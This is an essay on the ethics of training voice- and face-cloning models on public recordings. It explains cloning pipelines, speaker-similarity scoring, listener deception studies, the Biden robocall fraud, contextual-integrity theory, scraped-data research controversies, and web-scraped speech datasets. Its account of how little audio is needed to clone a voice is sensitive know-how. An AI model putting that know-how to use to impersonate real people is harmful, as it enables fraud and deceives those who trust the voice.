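# Should publicly posted recordings be fair game for training voice- and face-cloning models?

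## How voice and face cloning works, and what it takes from a posted recording

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that listeners take for a particular real person. Face cloning does the same with photographs and video. Both depend on generative models, which developers train on very large collections of human recordings, some of them from the open web. People post talks, podcasts, interviews and home videos so that others can hear and see them. The same files can help train a model that speaks in any voice, and a few seconds from one of them can be enough to make such a model speak as the person in it. Does posting a recording permit either use?

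A publicly posted recording is any audio, video or photograph of a person that anyone can open online, whoever posted it. Suppose a podcast host has 200 hours of episodes on an open feed, video versions of some of them, and a portrait on the show's page. She wants strangers to listen, and she has never said anything about AI. Someone could train a base model (a general speech, image or video generator) on her episodes and the speech of many other people. Someone could also make a clone of her from a sample, and someone could publish or sell that clone. Arguments about cloning tend to treat these three uses as one, although a different person may be responsible for each, and they use very different amounts of her recordings.

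### Training a base model

Current speech models train on more audio than any one person could record. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports more than 5 million hours in ten languages for the Chinese company Alibaba. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.1 million hours, from public and private collections, for a model by the San Francisco company Zyphra. OmniVoice, which covers over 600 languages, had 581,000 hours of open data, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). The host's whole archive would make up about one hour in 30,000 of Zyphra's training audio.

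Clark and colleagues describe what happens to such an archive in some detail. Software first splits each recording by speaker, and the developers keep only the stretches where two different methods agree on who is talking. A codec, which is a compression program, then turns every second of audio into 15 frames of ten codes each. In training, the model receives a text plus a clip of 1 to 60 seconds from elsewhere in the same recording, and it has to predict the codes of that same speaker saying that text. (The developers leave the clip out of a tenth of the examples, so that the model can also speak without one.)

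The model is trained to copy a voice from a clip. One of the host's episodes would supply both the clip and the recording that the model's output is compared with, so hers would be one of the voices it is trained to copy. Saying that the model learns how people in general sound somewhat understates this use of her voice.

It is harder to determine how much of her stays in the finished model. The smallest version of ZONOS3-Mini takes up 0.66 gigabytes, or about 108 bytes for each hour of training speech. Her 200 hours would have a share of some 22 kilobytes, while the same 200 hours in Zyphra's compressed format would fill 162 megabytes. The model is therefore too small to store all its training recordings, but her share is an average, and models retain some recordings more fully than others. A voice also takes far less space to describe than speech takes to store. Zyphra's own summary of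 a speaker is a list of 192 numbers, which fits in under a kilobyte. Plaintiffs in Illinois and the companies they are suing disagree over whether model weights contain anything that the law should call a voiceprint.

### Cloning one person from a sample

A reference recording is the sample a model uses to imitate a particular person. For speech, Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* gives a range of three to ten seconds for modern systems. The trailer for the host's show would therefore be enough to clone her voice, and taking the rest of her 200-hour archive offline would not help her.

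*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces how the requirements for cloning a voice have fallen. The earliest systems needed a large set of recordings of each speaker. Neural systems of the late 2010s needed only a modest amount of speech, but the developer had to train the model further on each new speaker and store a separate copy of it for that person. Later systems used speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from speech so that recordings of the same person give similar lists. A model that accepts such a list as an input can clone a new voice with no further training.

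Qwen3-TTS offers both of the quick cloning methods now in use, and *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares them. By default, the model receives the clip with its transcript and continues speaking in the same voice. Alternatively, it receives only the speaker embedding. The Qwen Team finds that the transcript method preserves more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The transcript is easy to get, since speech recognition software can produce one.

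Developers still train models further on a single person's recordings, which makes the other 199 hours valuable. Sun and colleagues note that embeddings capture intonation and emotion poorly, and that clones made from a few samples sometimes lack the expressiveness of a model fitted to one speaker. Somebody who wants to reproduce the host's laugh and her way of stalling before a hard question therefore has a reason to take all of her recordings.

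None of this requires her speech to have been in the base model's training data. Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, points out that models can imitate people who are absent from that data, though they do better with people who appear in it often. An agreement to keep the host out of training sets would therefore leave her as easy, or nearly as easy, to clone from a sample. The person making the clone doesn't need a company's cooperation either, since Zyphra has released the weights for ZONOS3-Mini, which runs in real time on a Pixel 9 phone.

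Face cloning uses a photograph or video as its sample. Bukingolts lists systems that animate a still image and others that alter an actor's recorded performance until it mimics another person's expressions. The host's portrait would work for the first kind and her video episodes for the second. Single models are also beginning to handle both voice and picture. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), researchers turned a generator that makes video with sound from a text description into a voice cloner by adding one layer and a fairly short round of training. On 674 pairings of a speaker with a text, from 30 speakers, its output was closer to the real voices than that of five dedicated cloning systems, as measured by speaker embeddings.

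### How software decides that two voices match

That kind of score needs explaining, because the same measurement turns up at nearly every stage of cloning and again in the law. A speaker embedding comes from a separate model. Its developers train it on recordings labeled by speaker until clips of one person land close together and clips of different people land far apart. To compare two clips, software computes their embeddings *a* and *b* and takes the cosine similarity:

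$$c = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then treats each list as an arrow in space and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a result near 1 means the arrows point in almost the same direction.

To turn a similarity of 0.68 into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold and treat every pair above it as one person. If a bank sets the threshold high, its phone line will reject customers who have a cold, and if the bank sets it low, the line will accept strangers. Engineers often quote the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) checked eleven speech models against the true speaker labels and found four with equal error rates under 2%, while another widely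 used model had 12%. Each model also has its own similarity scale, so a threshold that works for one can't be carried over to another.

Two different people's voices can have a high similarity score. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, matched each of 220 speakers with the most similar-sounding other person, and the matches had an average similarity of 0.6.

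Voice clones can score higher than genuine recordings on tests of similarity to a speaker's voice. On Zyphra's own test, which puts cosine similarity on a scale of 0 to 100, genuine recordings averaged 73.8 across 55 sets of recordings in different languages, while clones averaged 81.2. This is probably partly because a person sounds different from one recording to the next, while a clone stays close to its sample. Late in training, Zyphra had also rewarded its model for scoring well with the same similarity model it then used for the test, but the clones already had most of their lead before that stage, averaging 79.8.

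Face recognition works the same way. A model turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and software compares two lists and counts them as a match if their similarity passes a threshold. Anyone with one portrait of the host and a large enough collection of pictures can search for her in it, just as ten seconds of speech is enough to search for her in a collection of audio. The search shows where she appears in other people's files without creating a likeness of her. Some people will mind being found this way much more than being cloned.

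### Publishing the clone

Making a clone and letting others hear it are separate acts. Bukingolts distinguishes the operator who runs the system, the target it imitates, and the audience, and calls an impersonation "contained" when the operator is the only audience. If a fan has the host's voice read the weather only to him, the impersonation is contained until he posts the file. Some websites also let users build a speech model from sample files and share the model itself.

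The best-known published clone is probably the one of President Biden's voice in a January 2024 robocall, which told Democratic voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the political consultant Steven Kramer was behind the scheme. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, a service that offered instant cloning from $5 a month. Lingo Telecom transmitted the calls, estimated in the tens of thousands. Kramer was fined $6 million and Lingo Telecom $1 million.

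Publication takes nothing more from the target's recordings, but it uses up the trust of people who know the voice, which the host has spent 200 hours building.

### How often listeners accept a clone

Synthetic speech is a clone of the host if people would take it for her. The best evidence on whether they would is Tang and Groh's VIPBench, from November 2026. VIPBench collects 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about 100 American public figures. The real clips, 11.6 seconds long on average, came from interviews and podcasts on YouTube. Tang and Groh used some of them as reference recordings for Sonic 3, a commercial system from Cartesia. In each trial, a listener heard a real clip of a speaker, then a second clip, and answered whether the same person was speaking in both. When the second clip came from a different speaker, that speaker always had the same gender, age bracket and accent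 group, which made the test demanding.

| Second clip | Listeners answering "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| The same speaker in a different recording | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A different speaker, real recording | 26% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Listeners accepted the clones as the same person in 59% of their answers, only ten points below the rate for real recordings, which they rejected almost a third of the time. The gap is wider when counted by clip instead of by answer. Most listeners heard the right person in 58% of the clones and in 81% of the second real recordings.

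The exact numbers are not fully reliable because all the clones in the main set came from one system, each of those pairs had only about ten judgments, and the ten busiest listeners supplied 30% of all the answers. Listeners also accepted synthetic clips with high similarity scores less often than real clips with the same scores, for all eleven speech models. A threshold tuned on real speech will therefore overstate how often people accept a clone.

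To build VIPBench, Tang and Groh cloned the voices of 100 speakers from interviews posted on YouTube. The listeners consented to take part, but for the cloning, Tang and Groh had approval from a university ethics board. They have since released the audio.

Barrington and colleagues asked a similar question and got a higher figure. Their 304 listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. But the speakers had recorded all their clips for the researchers, answering set prompts, and the typical listener recognized two real clips of one speaker every time. Relative to how often listeners recognized the real voice, the two studies' results are closer than 80% and 59% suggest.

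People often get it wrong when asked whether a clip is fake. In the same study, a second group of 300 identified clones as AI 61% of the time and real voices as real 67% of the time. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, an online game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players caught 71% of the fakes, compared with 73% in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61% of those from commercial systems. Their accuracy on real recordings fell further, from 73% to 64%. The game drew volunteers and showed them the difficult fakes more often, so these are not rates for everyday life. Still, the drop suggests that voice cloning could harm the host even if nobody clones her, because some of her listeners may doubt a genuine episode.

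Her regular audience may be harder to fool than strangers, but the evidence is thin and some of it points the other way. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* argues that familiarity helps because people have robust mental images of the voices of partners and friends. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants familiar with a professor's voice recognized a clone of it in only 37% of cases.

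### Contextual integrity, and the view that public is public

Suppose someone does all three things with the host's files. The simplest view is that she has no privacy complaint, because she put the episodes where anyone could get them. This view gives a clear rule that doesn't depend on what she intended when she posted. Another point in its favor is that a human impressionist could study the same feed for months without wronging her.

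Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, built the theory of contextual integrity in large part to show what is wrong with that view. As Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, states it, privacy is neither secrecy nor control. Information about people moves around all the time, and privacy survives as long as it moves according to the legitimate norms of the social setting in question. To describe a flow of information, one has to fill in five parameters:

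- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which it moves, such as "in confidence," "with consent," "for sale" or "because the law requires it"

A medical example shows how they work. When a patient tells a physician about chest pains, the patient is both subject and sender, the physician is the recipient, the information is a symptom, and the principle is confidentiality. If the physician tells a cardiologist who will treat the patient, the recipient is new, but the norms of medicine allow for that. If the physician sells the information to a company that markets heart drugs, the subject and symptom stay the same, but the change in recipient and principle breaches those norms. Asking whether chest pains are "private information" would miss the breach.

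*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out the current version of the method. The analyst identifies the setting, describes the flow of information by its five parameters, finds the norms that govern such flows in that setting, and compares the flow with them. If the flow conforms, the inquiry ends. If it departs from a norm, or no norm covers it, the analyst evaluates the practice by asking who gains and who loses, then how it affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally whether it serves or damages the purposes of the setting.

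That last question is the most distinctive. Patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The answer can also go against the patient's wishes. Nissenbaum accepts that the theory may support sending information about a communicable disease to public health officials even if the patient objects. The theory treats consent as one transmission principle among many.

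Nissenbaum usually answers "public is public" by identifying which parameter of the information flow has changed. Ten people who each glimpse your shopping cart on a different day are different recipients from one company that records it every time. People on a street can see each other, but a video camera removes that reciprocity. She also denies that permission for one kind of information extends to whatever can be inferred from it. Target's customers accepted that the retailer knew what they bought, but not that it could tell from their purchases who was pregnant. The podcast host can object in a similar way to an embedding that picks her voice out of a million files, even though every number in it derives from episodes she gave away.

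Nissenbaum's theory has weaknesses, several of which she acknowledges. It presumes in favor of established norms, which may be only the habits of whoever has had power. It is hard to apply to data that have no meaning in any social setting, such as raw GPS coordinates or mouse clicks. The host's speech arguably becomes similar once it is converted to codec codes among 6 million hours of other speech. The theory's five parameters also don't include how data are used. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and she says she is increasingly persuaded.

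That omission is a problem for cloning. The fan who listens to an episode and the stranger who cuts ten seconds out of it download the same file from the same feed, under the same conditions. One can still separate them by calling the sound of the host's voice a different type of information from what she says, or by reading "for listening" into the transmission principle, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the description chosen. Publishing the clone is easier to judge, because her audience receives a message that seems to come from her but that she never sent, and few settings have norms that allow this. Training a base model may be the hardest of the three for the theory. Podcasting is only a couple of decades old and quite possibly has no norm about training, in which case one would skip the question of breach and ask who gains, who loses, and what becomes of podcasting.

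## The OkCupid data release and the research-ethics dispute over public data

Researchers who study social networks were arguing over the claim that "public is public" years before anyone could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. They collected profiles from dating sites and Facebook and mostly turned them into statistics about groups. Many of the same arguments now come up over recordings, but some of them worked only because the research produced statistics.

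### The OkCupid release

In May 2016 two master's students in Denmark, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. They had collected it between November 2014 and March 2015 with a scraper, a program that automatically copies the contents of web pages. The data included usernames, ages, genders, locations, religions, the kind of relationship or sex users were looking for, and their answers to about 2,600 of the questions OkCupid uses to match people.

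When asked whether the team had tried to anonymize the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public" (Zimmer, 2016, *Wired Editorial*). The team made the same defence in the draft paper that came with the file, writing that releasing the data "merely presents it in a more useful form."

Anyone with a search engine could find many of the OkCupid profiles, including photographs and sexual orientation. But a visitor could see someone's answers to the matching questions only after logging in and answering the same questions, as Fortune (2016) reported. In their *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset* (2016), the students Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær reply that accounts were free, that OkCupid's terms warned users that anything they submitted might become public, and that users could mark any answer as private. The scraper could not reach private answers. The students compare their work to taking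 pictures in an ordinary pub.

The strongest part of this defence is that users could make their answers private, and most left them visible. But they were visible to other people on a dating site, and the students made them available to everyone else.

Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær kept the usernames partly so they could go back for the profile texts, which they had forgotten to copy. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed in a tweet that he could connect the sexual preferences of more than 10,000 users to their real names with 90% accuracy, according to Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published*. The students answered that usernames are pseudonyms and very rarely real names.

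The students left out the photographs, partly because of storage and partly because they worried that face recognition software could identify everyone in the file by matching the pictures with Facebook. The photographs were more public than the answers, because they could be seen without logging in. By worrying about them anyway, the students made a large concession that public access does not settle the ethical question.

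The file was online for only a short time. According to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016), staff at the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share data, learned on a Wednesday that the file might identify people. They asked Kirkegaard to remove it or make it private, and he put it behind a password the next morning. The staff took it down on Friday, then closed the whole project after OkCupid filed a copyright claim that evening. Aarhus University, where Kirkegaard studied, disowned the work. The Danish data protection agency sent him questions but dropped the case in July 2017 without bringing charges. By then the paper had appeared in a journal he edited.

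Another OkCupid dataset, covering 59,946 San Francisco users, has drawn less controversy and is used to teach statistics. Its creator had permission from Christian Rudder, OkCupid's president, according to MaRDI, a German portal for mathematical research data. That permission came from the company, not the users.

### Tastes, Ties, and Time

Michael Zimmer, a scholar of information ethics, had encountered Kirkegaard's defence before. *But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) examines a Facebook dataset called "Tastes, Ties, and Time." Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, led by the sociologist Jason Kaufman, downloaded the profiles of one college's freshman class in March 2006 and did so again every year. The class had 1,640 students, and the team's assistants could view the profiles of 1,446 of them. The team added housing records from the college and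 released the first wave of data in September 2008. The National Science Foundation, which helped fund the project, requires some data sharing.

Unlike Kirkegaard, Kaufman's team took precautions. They removed names and contact details, replaced the students' favorite books and music with code numbers, and made other researchers sign an agreement not to identify anyone. They described the college only as an anonymous university in the Northeast.

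Zimmer identified the college without opening the dataset. The codebook, a free document describing the variables, showed a private college whose freshman class had 819 men and 821 women, and another description of the project placed it in New England. He searched a college guide for private coeducational colleges there with 5,000 to 7,500 undergraduates, which cut more than 2,000 candidates to seven. Only Harvard offered the set of majors listed in the codebook, which included Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations. Kaufman had also said in a recorded talk that freshmen choose up to seven friends to live with, which matches Harvard's housing system.

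Once the college was known, some of the students were easy to single out. The class had only one student from Montana, one from Wyoming, one Albanian and one Nepali. If a hometown newspaper had written about the student from Montana who got into Harvard, a reader with access to the data could have found that student's political views and sexual interests. Zimmer did not try to name anyone, so the case is evidence of weak protection but not of actual harm. Kaufman's team suspended access within two weeks of the release, and the data were still offline in May 2010. Removing names from recordings would protect people even less, because software can match the voices themselves.

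Kaufman's defence was that almost everything in the dataset was already on Facebook. He argued that a researcher taking notes in a public square would not be expected to ask everyone there for consent. Zimmer answers that an observer in a square sees only the people who happen to be present, has to choose whom to watch, and can only guess at most facts about them. Kaufman's team had a list of names from the college and collected data on a whole class, year after year, including details that such an observer could not see.

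Zimmer also objects to how the team got access to the profiles. The assistants were Harvard students, and Facebook then let users show a profile only to their own college network, so the assistants could have copied profiles that outsiders could not open. Zimmer infers that this was likely. The codebook supports his inference, since it includes a warning that a profile counted as "public" only from the viewpoint of the assistant who downloaded it.

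His broadest objection is to secondary use, the use of data for a purpose other than the one people shared it for. The students had posted for friends and classmates and had not authorized research. Zimmer thinks secondary use wrongs them even if no harm follows, because it takes away their control over where their information goes. Applied strictly, this objection would also condemn a sociologist who counts how many public profiles mention jazz. Zimmer has since argued against such sweeping rules, warning that a ban on ever quoting tweets could be paternalistic toward people who wrote them carefully for the public (Zimmer, 2018). The same concern would apply to the podcast host, who presumably wants to be quoted.

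### Why scraping rarely reaches an ethics board

Harvard's ethics board had approved the Facebook project without requiring consent. Kaufman explained that the team never talked to the students and only looked at their Facebook information. That explanation carries more weight under US rules than one might expect.

The main US policy on research with people is the Common Rule, which federal departments apply to research that they conduct, fund or regulate. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the federal health department, contains the current version. A person is a "human subject" in either of two situations:

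- The investigator obtains information by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them, and then uses it.
- The investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates *identifiable private information* about them.

Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, or if they provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public, as with a medical record.

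A scientist who downloads the host's podcast never interacts with her, and she published the episodes herself. Under this definition she is not a human subject, whatever the scientist makes from her voice. This probably explains why the VIPBench researchers had consent from their listeners but not from the people they cloned. The word "generates" might bring a few uses of public recordings under the definition. If software inferred an illness from the host's speech, the result would arguably be private information that she never published.

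Even private data can be exempt from the rule. Secondary research on identifiable private information needs no consent if the information is "publicly available," according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*. Read literally, this exemption might cover medical records that a hacker posted online. It is older than scraping on this scale. In *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived page for people seeking federal health research grants, officials explain that the exemption's earlier wording, "publicly available sources," referred to sources such as census data.

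Most scraping is never tested against these definitions. The Common Rule doesn't cover a company that trains a speech model with its own money, unless a federal agency regulates the work on other grounds. It didn't cover Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær either, both because they were private individuals and because they worked in Denmark, and they wrote that ethics review is only for research at universities. University review boards often treat public data as outside their remit. Most of the US board members and staff who answered one survey thought that researchers could collect such data without informed consent.

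### What people expect when researchers reuse their posts

In July 2016, two months after the OkCupid release, 268 people with public Twitter accounts answered a survey about academics who study tweets. Of these, 61% had not known researchers do this, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do it without permission. Respondents also rated how comfortable they would be with different ways a researcher might use one of their tweets.

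| What the researcher does with the tweet | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Has a program analyze it, with no human reading it | 17% |
| Analyzes it along with millions of others | 21% |
| Quotes it without a name | 26% |
| Reads it personally | 37% |
| Analyzes it along with a few dozen others | 47% |
| Quotes it with the username | 56% |
| Uses it after the author has deleted it | 64% |
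| Uses it without telling the author at all | 67% |

People minded more when researchers studied individuals rather than large groups. Other surveys found similar attitudes. British Twitter users were most comfortable when researchers asked for consent and removed names. In a study about using Twitter to monitor depression, people accepted tracking a population far more readily than assessing individuals.

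The respondents also objected more to not being asked for permission than to being studied. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% said they would agree, 33% said it would depend, and 14% said they would refuse.

These figures are only a rough guide to cloning. The respondents were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 93% lived in the United States. They were told beforehand that researchers usually never inform the people they study, which may have made some of them more critical. The survey did not cover companies or voices. Training a base model looks most like the second row of the table. No row covers a clone, which singles out one person even more than a quotation with a username does.

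### The case for reuse

The case against asking permission rests on the value of the research as well as on the data already being public. The Facebook data covered nearly an entire class over several years and came from what students did online, so they were free of the errors people make when they describe their own friendships in a questionnaire. *Taste, Ties, and Time*, a section of the sociologist Matthew Salganik's digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, credits the data with new knowledge about how social networks form. Researchers have also used public tweets to track disease and study how people respond to disasters, work that can benefit people who never posted anything.

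Asking everyone for consent burdens the people asked as well as the researcher. A person whose posts interest a hundred research groups would get a hundred requests and would soon stop reading them. In *I Didn't Sign Up for This!*, Hutton and Henderson (2020) call getting valid consent without overburdening people an open problem. They studied whether prevailing norms about sharing could replace some of the questions people are asked.

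Refusals also distort the results. Suppose a share *m* of people refuse, and let $\bar y_c$ and $\bar y_r$ be the averages of whatever the researcher is measuring among those who consent and those who refuse. The researcher sees only $\bar y_c$, which differs from the true average $\bar y$ by

$$\bar y_c - \bar y = m\,(\bar y_c - \bar y_r)$$

In the Twitter survey, 29% said they would opt out of all academic research if they could. If 10% of the people who stayed in a study posted about flu symptoms, compared with 20% of those who opted out, the true rate would be 12.9%, but the researcher would report 10%. Contacting more people would not reduce the error, because it depends on who refuses. Opt-outs would affect friendship data more, because a tie is usable only if both people agree. If 29% refused at random, about half of all ties would be lost (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50).

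Finally, a strict consent requirement would let powerful people veto research about themselves. A senator could refuse to take part in a study of how senators talk about immigrants. The Common Rule avoids a version of this problem because it does not count journalism, biography and similar work as research when the work focuses directly on specific individuals. A biographer therefore does not need an ethics board's approval or the subject's consent.

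### When the product is an imitation

These arguments are much weaker when someone wants to clone the podcast host. Asking her takes one email, so the burden of asking thousands of people is irrelevant, and there is no sample for her refusal to bias. If she says no, the clone isn't made, and the person who wanted it can hire a willing speaker.

Holding powerful people to account depends on what they really said. A journalist can use a recording of a senator's speech as evidence of that, but not a clone of the senator saying something similar. Satire is a partial exception, since an imitation can make a fair point about its target, but it still works when the audience knows it's an imitation.

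Some public benefits require clones. Tests like VIPBench help people trying to prevent fraud, and cloning from real interviews brings such tests closer to what a criminal would do. Still, 100 speakers are few enough to ask for permission. Barrington and colleagues used speakers who recorded for the study, though this made the speech less natural and perhaps the voices less familiar.

Kirkegaard's own defence is the weakest when applied to cloning. He could claim to have changed only the form of the OkCupid data, because its contents were already on the site. The host's clone can speak sentences that she never spoke, and these were never public. Anonymity, the protection researchers usually offer in place of consent, doesn't help either. Kaufman's team could reasonably try to strip identities from their data because they were studying friendships, but a clone of the host fails if nobody can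 connect it with her.

Zimmer's objection to secondary use applies equally to cloning and to counting jazz fans, so it can't explain why cloning seems so much worse. His point about dignity explains this better, because on that view the host could object even to the fan who keeps her cloned voice to himself, where it would be hard to point to any harm.

Training a base model is closer to the social science that researchers were defending. Each speaker contributes little, and asking all of them would be a huge task. Refusals could also skew the result, since the model would probably handle a dialect badly if most of its speakers refused. But the defence of reuse depends on producing knowledge that everyone can share. The Twitter survey asked about academic research, and even then several respondents said they would want payment or objected to others profiting from their ideas. A company that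 sells a speech model has to show what the public gets from it, and can't rely on the record of academic research to do so.

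## A speech dataset collected from the open web: Emilia

Academic and commercial uses are hard to keep apart in speech technology, because university groups collect much of the audio that companies can train on. For example, a group led by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, made Emilia, one of the largest open datasets for training speech generators, from podcasts and online videos. The group released it in August 2024, and its maintainers have since said that people may use about half of it in paid products.

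### From podcast to training data

Open datasets for speech generation used to consist mostly of audiobooks. Narrators read evenly, whereas people in conversation breathe audibly, stutter, repeat themselves and change speed. He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Emilia*, wanted models that could do the same, so the podcast host and her 200 hours of episodes are close to their ideal source. Their software would handle one of her episodes in six steps:

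1. It converts the file to a standard format.
2. It strips out the theme tune and other background sound, leaving the voices.
3. It works out who speaks when, by grouping stretches of speech that have similar speaker embeddings.
4. It cuts each person's speech into clips of 3 to 30 seconds.
5. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes each clip.
6. A filter discards clips with poor sound, clips that Whisper can't place in one of Emilia's six languages with 80% confidence, and clips much faster or slower than the rest of the episode.

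One server with eight graphics cards processed 667 hours of audio in about four hours, so the host's whole archive would take a little over an hour. About 39% of the 667 hours passed the filter, compared with 29% in an earlier trial reported in *Emilia* (2024). At those rates, her show would add about 60 to 80 hours to the dataset, including her guests' speech.

Amphion, the group's open-source audio project, distributes the clips through its *Emilia Dataset* page. Each clip is an MP3 file with a transcript and a speaker number, but no name. The dataset was built for training base models, but current cloning systems need only a clip and its transcript, so almost any entry could also be used to clone that speaker's voice without further work.

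The first version had 101,654 hours, about 95% of them in English or Chinese. In February 2025 the group added 114,000 hours from YODAS, a collection of YouTube videos, bringing the total to 216,000. Korean grew by the largest factor, from about 200 hours to 7,500. The group lowered its standard for sound quality to keep more of the added audio.

### Emilia2 and removal requests

Emilia2 followed in 2026. *EMILIA2* (2026) reports 229,388 hours of speech in 41 languages, from podcasts and their feeds, livestreams, interviews, public talks, film commentary and other sources. The dataset is only a little larger than the extended Emilia, but it keeps long passages intact, including conversations among two to six people with their pauses and changes of speaker. Models trained on it can generate a half-hour discussion between cloned voices.

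The Emilia2 team also filters out synthetic speech in English and Chinese, because so much of it is now online. For about 4.8 million examples, the team produces information that few podcast hosts expect an episode to yield. Software estimates the speaker's apparent age, gender, accent and emotion, and a language model uses these estimates to write a description of the voice. For some examples, the model also guesses who might be speaking and in what situation.

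So far the team has released only a test set of 118 recordings, totaling 23 hours. It includes a reference clip, 16 seconds long on average, for each of the 241 speakers, and ten annotators checked that each clip had the right voice. Once a journal or conference accepts the paper, the team plans to release the full dataset as a list of links to the original recordings, with transcripts and labels. The first Emilia distributes the audio itself. If the host took an episode offline, its link would no longer work for later users of the list.

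The team gives each recording a permanent identifier. When someone asks to remove a recording, the team can use the identifier to delete it from every part of the dataset it hosts and leave it out of later lists. The recording would remain in copies people have already downloaded, and in the team's own frozen copy unless the team changes that too. Deleting it would not change models already trained on it.

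The page for the first Emilia has no removal procedure. Its conditions apply to downloaders, who must share their contact details and agree to cover the group's costs if their use leads to legal claims. A speaker who wanted her clips removed would first have to find out that she is in the dataset, which has no names to search for. She could look for her own sentences in the transcripts, or compute an embedding of her voice and compare it with millions of clips. Deleting her clips from Emilia wouldn't remove them from other people's versions. *Emilia EN Pocket Mimi continuous latents*, for example, is a third party's re-encoded copy of the English part, for training another kind of model.

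### VoxCeleb, YODAS and Granary

Several other large speech datasets come from YouTube. For *VoxCeleb* (2017), Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman collected clips of more than 1,000 celebrities. Their software checked that the person on screen was the one speaking and used face recognition to confirm who it was. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) extended the method to over 6,000 celebrities. Unlike Emilia, VoxCeleb comes with the speakers' names. *Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018) used VoxCeleb for a website where visitors could find the YouTube celebrities whose voices were most like their own.

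*YODAS* has a much wider range of speakers. Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) gathered its speech from YouTube in more than 100 languages, and Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) doubled its size in *YODAS v3*. NVIDIA, which plaintiffs in Illinois are suing over its use of public recordings, drew on YODAS for *Granary* (2025).

| Dataset | Source | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb 1 and 2 | YouTube videos of celebrities | Nearly 3,000 hours, over 7,000 speakers | Recognizing speakers |
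| YODAS | YouTube videos with a Creative Commons license | Over 500,000 hours, 100+ languages | Speech recognition and general speech models |
| YODAS v3 | YouTube | Over 1.1 million hours, 147 languages | The same, with higher-quality audio |
| Granary | YODAS, another YouTube collection, European Parliament speeches and audiobooks | 25 languages | Speech recognition and translation |
| Emilia, extended | Podcasts, video sites and YODAS | 216,000 hours, 6 languages | Speech generation |
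| Emilia2 | Podcasts, livestreams, talks and other web audio | 229,000 hours, 41 languages | Long-form speech generation |

Granary and Emilia both use data from YODAS, so a single YouTube video can help train one model that transcribes speech and another that imitates how people speak, and the uploader's only choice was which license to use.

### A license is not the speaker's consent

The license is usually CC BY, a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell a work as long as they credit its creator. YouTube offers it to uploaders.

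Some uploaders put free licenses on material that isn't theirs. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a dataset of openly licensed text that includes transcripts of YouTube videos, reports "rampant license laundering" on the site. Its compilers picked more than 2,000 channels by hand instead of trusting the license labels.

Even the genuine owner of a recording can't license everything in it. Copyright covers the recording and usually belongs to whoever made it, while the right to control a voice or likeness stays with the person whose voice or likeness it is. Suppose a host interviews a guest and uploads the episode under CC BY. The guest agreed to be on the show, but the license doesn't show that he agreed to anything else. CC BY 4.0 explicitly doesn't license publicity, privacy or personality rights, though the licensor promises not to enforce any she holds herself, as far as others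 need this to use the work. The host may therefore have given up some of her own objections, but she can't give up her guest's. Even her own choice counts for less if she made it in 2014, when nobody could clone a voice from a ten-second clip.

The original Emilia has a CC BY-NC license, which rules out commercial use. But Amphion states that copyright in the audio stays with its original owners, so the group has no rights to the voices that it could pass on. The license may protect speakers incidentally by restricting what downloaders do.

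Discussions among the dataset's users show how easily people confuse a license with consent. In *Request to use Emilia-Yodas voice*, a user named heeheechoi asked whether they could use one speaker from the YODAS part of Emilia as the reference voice for a YouTube channel that might earn money. A maintainer answered that CC BY permits commercial use and suggested a credit line naming the dataset. Nobody in the thread mentioned the person whose voice it was. In *AI model traning*, another user, florent-martineau, asked about training a paid speech model on Emilia and was told that the YODAS part "should be fine." Training a model on thousands of people is very different from making one of them the voice of a channel, but both answers relied on the same license.

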